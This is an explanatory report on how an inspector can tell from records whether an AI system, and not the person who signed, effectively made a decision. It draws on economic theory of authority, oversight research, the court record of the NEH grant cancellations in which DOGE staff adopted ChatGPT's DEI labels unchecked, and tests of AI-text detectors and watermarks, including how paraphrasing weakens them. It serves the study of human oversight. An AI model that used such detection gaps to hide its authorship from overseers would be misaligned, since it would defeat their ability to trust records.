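# What Evidence in Internal Records Shows That an AI Effectively Made a Decision

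## What does it mean to say that an AI, and not the person who signed, made a decision?

Many organisations now have an AI system prepare a decision, such as whether to grant a loan or how to divide up the week's work, and then have a person approve it. A *sign-off* is the recorded act of approval. Sometimes the person who signs off has studied the case and could have decided otherwise. If the person only clicked a button, the organisation has in effect left the decision to the AI, which is *delegation* whether or not the organisation admits it. The paperwork can look much the same in both cases, which makes it hard for an *inspector* (an auditor, a regulator, a court, or software that works for one of them) to tell them apart from the paperwork alone.

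Suppose a company has agreed that humans will decide which projects over $10 million it funds. It receives about 200 such proposals a year. An AI system reads each proposal and its attachments (a budget, an engineering study and draft contracts) and writes an assessment of a few pages that ends with a recommendation to fund or reject the project. A manager sees the assessment on a screen, with the attachments one click away, and clicks "approve" to put the recommendation into effect. At the end of the year, an inspector receives the files and has to say whether humans made the decisions.

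### Why anyone would restrict delegation

The company might do better by letting the AI choose. If the AI's assessments are more accurate than the manager's, a rule that keeps the manager in charge costs the company money, and somebody has to explain what benefit justifies that cost.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a very general answer. It argues that economies and states have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without people. People steer them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying to, because a firm or ministry that depends on human work and judgment has to keep people willing and able to supply it. As AI takes over the work and the judgment, both kinds of influence shrink. This can happen without any AI seizing power, since firms hand over decisions because rivals that do so act faster and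 more cheaply. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that individually reasonable transfers of decisions to AI can together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change course.

This is an argument about where incentives lead, and nobody has measured the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open question how to distinguish supporting human judgment from displacing human influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, does not treat deference to an AI as in itself a sign of disempowerment or a problem. Still, two of the proposals in *Gradual Disempowerment* bear directly on the company: tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. Both depend on someone being able to tell which decisions the AI made.

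Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to get round such rules, and to try harder when a rule sacrifices more value. The easiest way for the company in the example is to have someone keep pressing the button without reading first.

An AI can come to make decisions in a manager's place without anyone intending it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review research on why human supervision of automated systems decays. People who approve one request after another stop attending to what they approve, and the system produces material faster than its supervisor can read it. People who see the AI's answer before forming their own tend to agree with it, and the skills needed for checking fade with disuse. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as security, digital investigation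 and AI safety. They describe operators who gradually hand over authority they never meant to give, and conclude that anyone looking for such cases must examine how the humans responded as well as what the AI did. They had no confirmed incident of lost control to test their framework against, so their account is informed opinion more than measurement. But it fits the older research, and it implies that a company may sincerely report that its managers decide when the AI effectively does.

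### Formal and real authority

Economists had terms for this situation before AI systems wrote assessments. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have rights over a board that they barely control, and top executives often approve their divisions' projects with little scrutiny.

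The core of their theory is a small model. A principal, who has the right to decide, and an agent, who makes proposals, face several possible projects whose value neither knows at the start. In the company the manager is the principal and the AI takes the agent's place. The principal learns the true values with probability *E*, at a cost *g(E)* in time and effort that rises ever more steeply. The agent learns them with probability *e*. The principal's best project is worth *B* to her. If the agent's favourite goes ahead instead, she can expect only a fraction *α* of that, where *α* measures how far their interests coincide. Her expected payoff is

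*E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)*

When the principal is informed, she picks her own best project. When only the agent is informed, she accepts its proposal, because her expected benefit, *αB*, is better than nothing and choosing blindly could be much worse. Aghion and Tirole say that she "optimally rubber-stamps" the proposal. The agent then has real authority, although the principal could have overruled it.

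The formula also gives the value of checking. Each extra unit of probability that the principal is informed is worth *(1 − αe)B* to her, before she counts the effort. Suppose the adviser is mediocre, with *e* = 0.5 and *α* = 0.6. Checking is then worth 0.70*B*. With a strong and well-aligned adviser, at *e* = 0.95 and *α* = 0.9, it is worth about 0.15*B*. The better the AI, the less reason the manager has to look. If the manager informs herself about one project in ten, the strong adviser has real authority over (1 − 0.1) × 0.95, or roughly 86%, of the projects. That comes to some 171 of the 200, and she had the right to refuse every one of them. (The numbers are illustrative; the relationship is the model's.)

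A superior with many subordinates has less attention for each, and one who must decide quickly makes only a cursory investigation. An AI that can produce a year's assessments in an afternoon creates both overload and urgency.

Aghion and Tirole wrote about people, and parts of their model apply poorly to AI. Their agent works harder when the boss interferes less, because he wants his own projects to go through, and it is unclear what would correspond to that in software. The part about information does apply. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, observe that whoever controls which evidence and alternatives reach the decision-maker can shape the decision without having the right to approve it. If the AI leaves a cheaper way to build the plant out of its assessment, it has settled part of the matter before the manager reads the assessment. *Policy myopia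 as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) applies the distinction to whole societies, in which people would keep their votes and formal authority while actual power moved elsewhere.

Aghion and Tirole distinguish rubber-stamping from forbearance, in which a superior knows enough to intervene but holds back in minor matters so as not to discourage initiative. Both produce a long row of approvals, which complicates the inspector's work. Forbearance is a poor excuse here, though, because the company's promise covers the projects that are not minor.

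### Three meanings of "the human decided"

The phrase can mean that the manager's judgment had an *effect*, so that a different judgment would have changed the outcome. It can mean that she actually gave the project *consideration*. Or it can mean that she had the *power to refuse* and the competence to use it. People switch between these meanings, and a company under inspection will pick the one that suits it.

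Effect is the easiest to satisfy. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a gate, a human act without which the process yields no decision, from a switch, which lets a human intervene in a process that otherwise runs by itself. A mandatory sign-off is a gate even when it is routine, so the company's "approve" button makes the manager causally necessary to every project. But the process requires only her click, which she can give without exercising judgment. Baum and Laux add that a person who must approve every decision and does so without genuine judgment is not an overseer.

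An AI's effect can be measured across many decisions. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) defines the human's share of responsibility as *H(X|Y) / H(X)*, where *X* is the human's choice, *Y* is the system's output, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The ratio is the fraction of uncertainty about the manager's choices that remains once the AI's recommendations are known. It is 0 if she always follows the AI and 1 if her choices are unrelated to its output. Suppose the AI recommends funding half the projects, and she departs from 5% of its recommendations, equally often when it recommends funding and when it recommends rejection. Her share is then about 0.29. If she departs from only 1%, it is about 0.08.

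Douer and Meyer tested their theory in two laboratory experiments in which people classified items with the help of automated systems of varying quality. The shares the theory predicted correlated strongly with those they observed. They conclude that a human working with a far more capable system will contribute little, whatever her formal role. However, their measure captures only what the human adds to the outcome, not whether she thought about the decision. A manager who tossed a coin would score 1, while one who studied every file and independently reached the AI's answer each time would score 0.

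A person can consider a decision to a greater or lesser degree. Baum and Laux ask whether the person forms a judgment independently of the AI system or through it. A judge who weighs a computer's risk score against her own knowledge of the case forms her judgment independently, while a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only in an AI-generated overlay forms his through the system. A manager may think hard for an hour about an AI's assessment of a project, but if she opens none of the attached documents, she has thought about the project as the AI described it.

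*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) offers a useful list for judging whether a person had the power to refuse. An effective overseer needs causal power (her "no" must stop the project), epistemic access (she must know enough about the project and the AI), self-control (she must be free and attentive enough to act on her judgment) and fitting intentions. The paper also warns of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an office that ignores objections by default. The list is meant to reduce risk, so it requires more than the company promised. A manager who funds a bad project to please a friend lacks fitting intentions, but she has still made the decision.

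The way an organisation arranges work can remove this power without any change to the AI. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) gives the example of an AI that recommends who should do which task. In one workplace, staff may question the recommendations and a manager decides, while in another the same recommendations are default assignments and employees must justify every departure. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers in healthcare, finance and management, found both kinds of arrangement. Clinicians kept the final say over what the AI suggested, whereas in finance the system held authority over the consequential decision and workers had to explain it to customers.

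Four managers at the company show where the meanings part.

| What the manager does | Effect | Consideration | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| An experienced engineer approves without reading; her "no" would have stopped the project | Yes | No | Yes, but unused |
| A manager studies the file for two hours; if he objects, head office follows the AI anyway | No | Yes | No |
| A manager reads everything and could stop the project, but cannot follow the engineering study | Yes | Yes | No, for lack of competence |
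| A manager reads, understands and agrees with the AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A person has the power to refuse only if a refusal would take effect and the person is competent to judge the proposal. Consideration is separate, since someone can have that power without using it to weigh the proposal, or weigh the proposal without having that power. *Genuine review* requires both, and a promise that humans will decide is worth little unless it requires both too. A *rubber stamp* is a sign-off given without any review that could have changed the outcome. The engineer gave one by not considering a proposal that he could have refused, and the manager whom head office ignores gave one because his review could not change the outcome. The manager who cannot follow the engineering study falls in between, and legal tests of human involvement differ on how much they would require of him. The manager in the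 last row agrees with the AI but has still made the decision.

### Why the files give only indirect evidence

Computers don't log any of the three things these meanings describe. Whether the manager's judgment had an effect depends on what would have happened if she had judged differently, and the file contains only what did happen. Her consideration takes place in her head. Her power to refuse depends partly on how the company treats managers who refuse, which few companies write down.

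An *override*, a decision that departs from the AI's recommendation, comes closest to direct proof that the person made the decision, at least for the project concerned. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but they add that a subordinate who knows a project will fail does not propose it. Similarly, if engineers have tuned the AI on the manager's past choices, it may recommend only what she would have picked, so she could have a good deal of influence even if she never overrides it.

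Arms-control researchers face a starker version of this difficulty, because a remote-controlled armed drone and one that selects its own targets can differ only in software. *Working Paper #2* (2018), from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), calls it virtually impossible to verify that software lacks an autonomous option. It proposes checking the records of attacks afterwards, an idea that Altmann and Mark Gubrud put forward in 2013. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) lists what those records would hold: the video and data that the operator saw, a camera view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, the times, and the names of the operator and the commander. A funding file holds far less. Even the drone records would prove only that a person gave the order with the picture in view, and whether that person weighed the picture would still have to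 be inferred. Altmann's grounds for suspicion are also indirect, such as reactions that seem too fast for a human, or more groups of drones than the available operators could plausibly control.

The inspector of the company's files has to reason in the same way, from what a person who was really deciding would have done and what traces that would have left. The signed document alone is a poor place to look for them. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) describes a student who types every word of a text whose central thesis came from an AI, and no reader of the finished text could know. The inspector therefore needs the records that lie behind it:

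- Drafts and version history can show who wrote a passage first, and whether anything of substance changed between the AI's assessment and the signed text.
- Prompts and AI outputs can show what the manager asked for, what the AI proposed unasked, and whether she had stated a view before she saw the AI's.
- Approval logs, the record of who approved what and when, can show the order and the pace of the sign-offs.
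- Access logs can show which attachments she opened, when, and how long they stayed open.
- Rationales, the written reasons for each decision, can show whether she relied on anything that the AI's assessment did not contain.
- Messages and meeting notes can show doubts, questions and quarrels, and what became of the last manager who said no.

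## What did the records show when ChatGPT was used to cancel humanities grants?

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that pays for work by scholars, museums and archives. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh chose which grants to cancel with help from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Both were in their twenties and new to government, and they worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump had created that January. The letters to the grantees carried the name of Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman.

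The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), a federation of scholarly associations, sued with other groups, and the Authors Guild and several grantees brought a second suit. The litigation produced thousands of internal documents and sworn testimony from the people who wrote them, so this is the best-documented case of its kind. Judge McMahon decided both suits for the plaintiffs on 7 May 2026, and her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the records. The American Historical Association's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the brief for one group of plaintiffs, adds detail but was written to support their case.

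### A first file with no AI in it

The government first gave the court 27 documents, all from inside NEH, as the record of the decision. They did not identify who had chosen the grants or by what criteria, and they did not mention DOGE's role, keyword searches or AI. McMahon ruled in December 2025 that this could not be the whole record, and the government then produced about 3,700 more documents.

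The extra material changed the result. Earlier in 2025, before the plaintiffs had obtained any internal documents, the same judge had found that they were not yet likely to prove that DOGE acted without authority. With the fuller record, she found that the evidence allowed only the conclusion that it had. An inspector who had accepted the 27 documents as complete would have seen an agency cancelling its own grants under its chairman's name.

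### The staff's ratings and the chatbot's answers

The oldest useful record is a spreadsheet that NEH staff made. In February 2025, after the president issued orders against "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI) and related subjects, the agency's chief information officer asked staff to review every grant since January 2021. They rated each one high, medium or low for its connection to those subjects, or "N/A" if they saw none. McDonald later testified that the review was meant to find grants that might be cancelled.

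The spreadsheet shows that people began looking for grants to cut before anyone consulted a chatbot. It also records how staff rated the same grants before ChatGPT did, and inspectors rarely have an earlier human judgment to compare with an AI's. Where staff had rated a grant N/A and ChatGPT later answered "yes", the two records together show that ChatGPT added it.

Fox had made up his mind about some grants before he saw those ratings. Before he first met the agency's leaders on 12 March, he had searched grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality" and sorted the results under "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". That day, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years, with about $322 million unspent that the government could "presumably" claw back. Fox says he discarded the keyword list. But he emailed it to himself on 3 April, the day he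 finished sending the cancellations, according to the American Historical Association's brief.

Fox then turned to the grants that the staff had rated N/A. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked the same question every time, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation, in under 120 characters. According to the prompt quoted in the brief, he also told it not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description".

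The prompt is the only record of the standard that ChatGPT applied. The words "at all" set a very low bar, and Fox did not define DEI. The prompt also shows that ChatGPT could not have weighed the applications or peer reviews, because Fox did not provide them, and that he did not ask about scholarly merit. It is unclear why he banned the two phrases. The ban would have made the answers look less like a machine's summaries, but ChatGPT did not always follow it. The sentence explaining its "yes" for a history of the plastics industry starts with "This description" and runs well past 120 characters.

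ChatGPT gave stranger reasons for flagging other grants. It linked the restoration of the oldest building in Albany to DEI because the project meant "preserving and celebrating" Dutch colonial architecture. It flagged the digitising of old Boston Pops concerts on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion. Fortune (2026) found that the cancelled grants included $350,000 to replace a museum's heating and air conditioning. These answers are the best sign in the documents themselves that nobody checked ChatGPT's work, but they fit equally well with someone reading them and not caring.

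Fox pasted the answers word for word into the list he sent to McDonald, in a column headed "DEI Rationale". For grants that the staff had flagged, the column contains the stock phrase "NEH identified DEI involvement", as shown in the court exhibit that became the American Historical Association's *Grants Implicated by Equal Protection Claim* (2026). For the others, it contains ChatGPT's sentence, with no label identifying the source. Anyone who has both spreadsheets can match the sentences and prove who wrote them without guessing from the style. McDonald, who had only the list Fox sent him, read the rationales and testified that he never knew a chatbot had written them.

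### What the numbers count

Neither the opinion nor the brief's account of the facts gives the share of proposals that ChatGPT itself labelled as DEI. Particle.news' *Court Filings Show DOGE Used ChatGPT to Purge NEH Grants* reported that the review labelled 1,057 of 1,163 proposals as DEI, or about 91%. But 1,057 is the length of the merged list, which combines the grants that staff had flagged with those that ChatGPT had, so 91% is not ChatGPT's own rate. The total is also off by one, because the descriptions fill rows 2 to 1163 of Fox's spreadsheet, which makes 1,162. ACLS (2026) lists the spreadsheet of ChatGPT's answers among the documents from the case, and counting the "yes" answers there would give the rate.

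The other common figure, 97%, measures something else: the share of active grants that the government cancelled, whatever the reason.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1,162 | Descriptions that Fox gave to ChatGPT |
| 1,057 | Grants marked "Yes" for DEI, by the staff's ratings or by ChatGPT |
| about 420 | Grants cancelled without any DEI mark (1,477 less 1,057) |
| 1,477 | All grants cancelled |
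| about 40 | Biden-era grants kept |

A news story on TribLive has the DOGE team using ChatGPT instead of the staff's evaluations. The merged list proves that they used both.

### The emails and the letters

The spreadsheets show who classified the grants, but the plaintiffs needed the emails to establish whether anyone could have overruled the result.

On 31 March Fox wrote to McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and would prefer him to "remain on our side". After the two spoke later that day, McDonald wrote that, as he understood it, DOGE would now cancel the staff-flagged grants that NEH had been preparing to cancel, as well as those the staff had rated N/A. As instructed, McDonald had held back only the few grants that did not seem to conflict with the administration's priorities, such as the papers of George Washington.

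The next morning, McDonald called the N/A projects "harmless" and recommended sparing any grant whose DEI Rationale showed no real connection to DEI. But he conceded that "as you've made clear, it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the recommendation. McDonald had considered the chatbot's reasons and found some of them worthless, but he had no power to refuse, like the manager whom head office ignores.

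The letters were the formal sign-off, but they would have misled anyone who relied on them. DOGE staff drafted them, typed "/s/ Michael McDonald" at the bottom and sent them from a Microsoft account outside the agency's usual email. The sending address was the only outward clue that McDonald might not have written them. The version reproduced in the opinion gives the agency's priorities and the president's agenda as reasons and doesn't mention DEI or ChatGPT.

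### What only the testimony supplied

Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Adam Wolfson, an assistant chair at NEH, gave sworn testimony in January 2026. Several facts that mattered to the case came only from that testimony.

Cavanaugh said that he and Fox had looked at each grant's description, its amount and whether money remained, but had opened no applications. The spreadsheets could not have proved this, because not opening a file creates no document, though an access log might have shown it. Fox said he did not know what ChatGPT understood by DEI. Techdirt's *Turns Out The DOGE Bros Who Killed Humanities Grants Are Kinda Sensitive* reports from his deposition that nobody had told him to use a chatbot. Cavanaugh also admitted that there was no "pressure from the top" and that the email had claimed it to hurry McDonald along. An inspector who had only that email would reasonably have concluded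 that the real decision came from the White House.

The testimony was also misleading. McDonald swore that he "was the final decider". McMahon did not believe him, because of McDonald's own email of 1 April and because McDonald could not explain why some grants had survived while similar ones had not. Fox called the chatbot's answers an "intermediary step", which implies that a person judged them afterwards, but neither he nor the government could point to one grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. In both cases, what people wrote at the time was better evidence than what they said later, during a lawsuit.

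All three men used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and some of their messages are permanently lost. The judge declined to penalise the government because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not shown that anyone deleted them to hide evidence. An inspector might not be able to establish what happened without such messages.

From the documents alone, an inspector could have proved that ChatGPT wrote many of the reasons and that McDonald did not have the final say. The inspector could only have inferred whether Fox and Cavanaugh weighed the answers before adopting them, mostly from how bad some of the answers were. This assumes the inspector got the 3,700 documents as well as the first 27.

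### Whom the court held to have decided

The government maintained that McDonald had made the final decision and that DOGE had only advised him, in a lawful effort to carry out the president's orders and reduce spending. It accepted that a perceived link to DEI was the reason for cancelling grants. But it argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out context and inform the rationales, and that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT, not the government. Those last two claims are hard to reconcile, because if the classifications came from ChatGPT, people had relied on it for much more than context.

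McMahon held that Fox and Cavanaugh were the "de facto ultimate decisionmakers". McDonald's only decision was to let them use his name, which she called a "fig leaf". Congress had given authority over the grants to the chairman and none to DOGE, so the cancellations were unlawful on that ground alone. McMahon did not object to deference itself. Wolfson had testified that NEH's chairs normally accept more than 90% of the advisory council's recommendations because they trust the expert review behind them, and McMahon described that as the process working as Congress intended.

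She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers wholesale, so it could not blame the chatbot, just as a lawyer who files a brief with AI-invented citations cannot blame the AI. She reasoned that when a government adopts an AI's classifications in its official acts, they count as the government's own under the Constitution. On that basis, she found that the cancellations had also violated the guarantees of free speech and equal protection.

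This rule is about responsibility, and it would hold whether or not anyone had thought about ChatGPT's answers. The judge found not "a scintilla of evidence" that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed them. She could still hold that the two men made the decisions, because the legal question was which people had used the power and whether it was theirs to use. An inspector enforcing a promise that humans will decide would have to determine whether they actually did, and on the same facts he could call many of these cancellations rubber stamps.

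### Which steps ChatGPT settled

Whether "the AI decided" depends on the step. People decided to cut grants, to start with those from the Biden years, to ask a chatbot whether grants involved DEI, and to cancel those for which it answered "yes". For the grants that staff had rated N/A, ChatGPT then determined whether each one counted as DEI and wrote the reason.

If ChatGPT answered "yes" when asked whether a grant related to DEI, that answer was final. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep, and the record contains no example of a person overruling the chatbot to keep one. So for these grants, no person exercised judgment between the classification and the cancellation.

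However, a "no" from ChatGPT protected few grants. Once they had their DEI list, Fox and Cavanaugh went on to the roughly 460 Biden-era grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had marked, and about 420 of these were cancelled too. Those that remained were mostly archival projects, such as the papers of Washington and Jefferson. If ChatGPT had answered "no" about a documentary or a novelist's letters, the grant would very probably still have been cancelled in the same few days, but without the DEI label. ChatGPT therefore had much less effect on which grants survived than the headlines suggested. People had settled most of the outcomes when they decided to start with what McDonald called "a clean slate".

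ChatGPT did change the reasons for cancelling grants, and those reasons had legal consequences. McMahon found hundreds of cases in which ChatGPT's sentence showed that it had flagged a grant solely because the project concerned a particular race, sex or other protected group. ChatGPT flagged one grant, for a documentary about the 1873 Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black citizens in Louisiana, because the massacre had affected Black civil rights. McDonald testified that he disagreed. Fox, asked under oath ten months after ChatGPT flagged the grant, said the chatbot was right because the film was "focused on a singular race". His answer is good evidence that he would have made the same choice without ChatGPT, but much weaker evidence that he gave the film any thought in March 2025.

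## How reliably can an inspector tell that an AI wrote a text?

In the NEH case, an inspector could match many of the reasons to the spreadsheet of ChatGPT's answers and so prove that ChatGPT wrote them. Most organisations' files contain no such record. The inspector of the company's project files has only a rationale with a manager's name under it, and must judge from the wording who wrote it.

The best detection tools of late 2026 nearly always identify a page or more of unedited English from a chatbot, and they very rarely flag a page that a person wrote alone. They are much less informative about text that a person wrote and an AI then polished, and nobody seems to have tested them on the two-line notes that fill many approval files. Knowing who wrote a text doesn't settle who made the decision, though inspectors will often start with that question.

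### How detection works

An *AI-text detector* is software for judging whether an AI wrote a text. Most commercial detectors are classifiers. Their makers collect many texts by people and by AI systems, label each one, and train a model to separate the two groups. The model gives any new text a score, usually between 0 and 1. Pangram, a commercial detector that appears in much of the research, works this way.

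Other detectors need no labelled examples. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word and chooses mostly among the more likely ones, so its text tends to contain fewer surprising words than a person's. Binoculars, a free detector of this kind, measures how improbable a text's words are under one language model and divides the result by a baseline it computes with a second, closely related model. Without the baseline, a text on an unusual subject would look human just because its words are rare.

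An inspector can also ask a general AI model whether an AI wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 such models, giving each the same instructions and one document at a time. Each model had to list the features that pointed to a human or an AI, quote the relevant passages, and estimate how much of the prose an AI had produced. The study counted an estimate of half or more as a verdict of "AI", and asked separately who had supplied the ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 judged the prose correctly 94% of the time in November 2026. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, was right only 55% of the time, so researchers had good reason for long dismissing this method. The choice of model still matters a great deal, as Nemotron 3.5, a freely downloadable model from October 2026, identified just 56% of the texts that an AI had written outright.

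Unlike most detectors, a general model also gives reasons for its verdict, which an inspector can check against the text. But those reasons may not be what produced the verdict. Claude Opus 5.5's explanations sometimes cited a date before chatbots existed as proof that a human wrote the text. Yet when Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, Opus 5.5 and two other leading models each changed at most four verdicts.

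Watermarks work differently, because the AI's developer has to add them while the system is writing. In a well-known scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" half, with a new division at every word, and the system slightly favours green words. A reader notices nothing. Someone who knows the rule counts the green words, *g*, among the total, *T*, and computes

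*z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)*

The score *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green words exceeds what chance would give. If the system picks green words three times in four, a 400-word rationale contains about 300, so *z* is 10, which essentially never happens by chance. At the same rate, a 20-word note contains about 15, so *z* is 2.2, and roughly one unmarked note in 50 would score as high by chance.

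Stock phrases are even harder to watermark, because a system that has to write "in accordance with company policy" can't vary its words to embed a mark. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) also notes that paraphrasing weakens watermarks. The inspector also needs the AI's developer to cooperate. According to *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026), OpenAI had not released a watermarking tool because it worried about stigmatising people who rely on AI to improve their writing, such as non-native speakers of English.

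The remaining method is to read the text and judge whether an AI wrote it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises the discouraging research on this method. In six experiments with 4,600 participants, people recognised AI-written self-descriptions 50–52% of the time, no better than chance. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. People who use AI for their own writing every day did much better.

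In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) asked five admissions officers at an American master's programme to rate up to 100 essays each. Given one AI-written essay and one human-written essay, an officer would have rated the AI-written one as more suspicious about 70% of the time. The researchers used GPTZero, a commercial detector, to label the essays, so the experiment measured how far the officers agreed with the detector. An inspector who says that a rationale "reads like ChatGPT" is likely to be wrong fairly often.

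### Missed cases and false accusations

Someone has to choose a threshold to turn a detector's score into a verdict. Lowering the threshold makes the detector flag more of the texts that an AI wrote, which raises its *detection rate*, but also more of the texts that people wrote, which raises its *false positive rate*. Makers of commercial detectors mostly choose high thresholds because a false accusation does more harm than a missed case. As a result, a flag is stronger evidence that an AI wrote a text than the absence of a flag is that a person did.

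A detector threshold that works on one kind of text may fail on another. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) scanned 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 with two free detectors, Binoculars and an open model from Pangram's makers. They set each threshold to flag 1% of the human texts in a standard test collection. AI had written almost nothing on the web before 2022, so practically every flag on an English page from that period was a mistake. The open Pangram model flagged 4.5% of those pages and Binoculars flagged 3.0%, compared with the 1% target.

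One remedy is to require two different kinds of detector to agree. On the older pages, the two tools made mistakes almost independently, and both flagged the same page only about 0.3% of the time. Requiring agreement also lowers the detection rate. On a large benchmark of AI texts, each tool alone caught about 72%, but only 58% were flagged by both.

Adjusting a single detection tool's threshold can achieve little. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) raised Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 on a set of recent scientific abstracts. The share of AI-rewritten abstracts that it missed rose from 10.5% to 13.8%, while the share of published originals that it flagged barely fell, from 15.8% to 14.9%. Most scores are presumably close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold in the middle of the scale doesn't change how those abstracts are classified.

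### What the best tools can do

The largest recent test is the one by Desai and colleagues. It covers 36,427 documents from 24 existing collections, among them student essays, peer reviews, news, fiction and encyclopedia articles. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught about 97% of the texts that an AI had written outright. Of 9,687 English documents that people had certainly or almost certainly written, Pangram flagged none and Carbon flagged one. (Finding none among 9,687 still leaves room for a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000.)

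One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker and another for Google DeepMind, so the companies behind both tools were involved in the test. However, other evidence supports the same conclusion. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two as AI-written. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on essays from nearly 7,500 applications to the master's programme, and it flagged almost none from the three years before applicants could have used ChatGPT. By 2025, 56% of applicants had submitted at least one essay that GPTZero labelled as mainly AI-written, although the programme forbade this.

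The results look less clear on new material. Desai and colleagues also collected 1,000 American news and opinion articles published on 10 and 11 November 2026, after the release of every tool in the test. Pangram labelled 812 of them human. Carbon flagged 0.5% of those 812 as AI, and three other leading models flagged between 1.8% and 5%. Nobody knows who wrote the articles, so some of these flags may be correct and Pangram wrong. Carbon also labelled as human more than a fifth of the 188 articles that Pangram labelled AI. In all, the two tools disagreed on about 45 of the 1,000 articles, although they had tied on the older collections. This test is closer to an inspector's work, which involves new documents of unknown origin.

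Many people formed their view of detectors in 2023, when the tools were much worse. Chambers and Kelley recount that OpenAI released detectors and then withdrew them as problems with accuracy and bias came to light. We can infer little about Pangram 4.1 from those failures. But a classifier can still fail for one of the same reasons, by learning the peculiarities of its training texts instead of anything general about AI writing.

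Pudasaini and colleagues built a simple detector from 30 measurable features, such as vocabulary variety and repetition. On two public benchmarks it scored 0.97 and 0.80 on a measure that combines catches and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Its performance fell sharply when they trained it on one collection and tested it on another, and the features that mattered most differed between the benchmarks. In one benchmark, much of the human writing was fiction or text whose writers were disguising their style, while the other drew on sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit. Commercial detectors train on far more varied material, so they should suffer less, but one that scores well on essays and short stories may still score poorly on funding rationales.

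### When a person wrote the text and an AI polished it

Office software now offers to improve a paragraph with one click, so many managers' rationales will mix human and AI writing. A detector's result is hardest to interpret for these mixed texts.

Karr and colleagues took 642 abstracts of scholarly papers, half of them from 2013–15. They had an AI model improve the prose of each abstract and, separately, write a new abstract from the paper. Then they ran everything through GPTZero and Pangram 3.2, an earlier version than the one in the November test.

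| Text | Flagged by Pangram 3.2 | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–15 abstracts as published | 0% | 0% |
| The same abstracts, improved by AI | 64% | 38% |
| New abstracts for the same papers, written by AI | 97% | 84% |
| 2023–25 abstracts as published | 15% | 9% |

Pangram flagged most of the improved abstracts as AI, even though the scientists had done all the research and written the first version of each. The flags were right in the sense that an AI had chosen many of the words, since it had instructions to rework the prose and not just correct the grammar. But an inspector who takes "AI" to mean "the manager didn't write this" would be wrong about a manager who drafted every argument and then had an AI improve the text.

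Definitions of AI writing also differ in how much AI editing they allow. Desai and colleagues counted a human text as AI prose if it had passed through an AI at all, even in a collection where the lightest edits changed about 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only after a certain amount of editing. Because the definitions differed so much, the researchers left Pangram's results on edited texts out of the comparison. The leading general models labelled the prose of edited texts "AI" a little over 80% of the time.

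Isley and colleagues explain that GPTZero sorts documents into three classes. "Human" means people wrote all of the text. "Mixed" means it contains both human and AI passages. "AI written" means the text came mainly from an AI, including human text that an AI rewrote. A manager's own draft that an AI rewrote could therefore end up in the same class as an AI-written rationale that she never read. The researchers counted only high-confidence "AI written" results, and note that this misses applicants who used AI for part of an essay.

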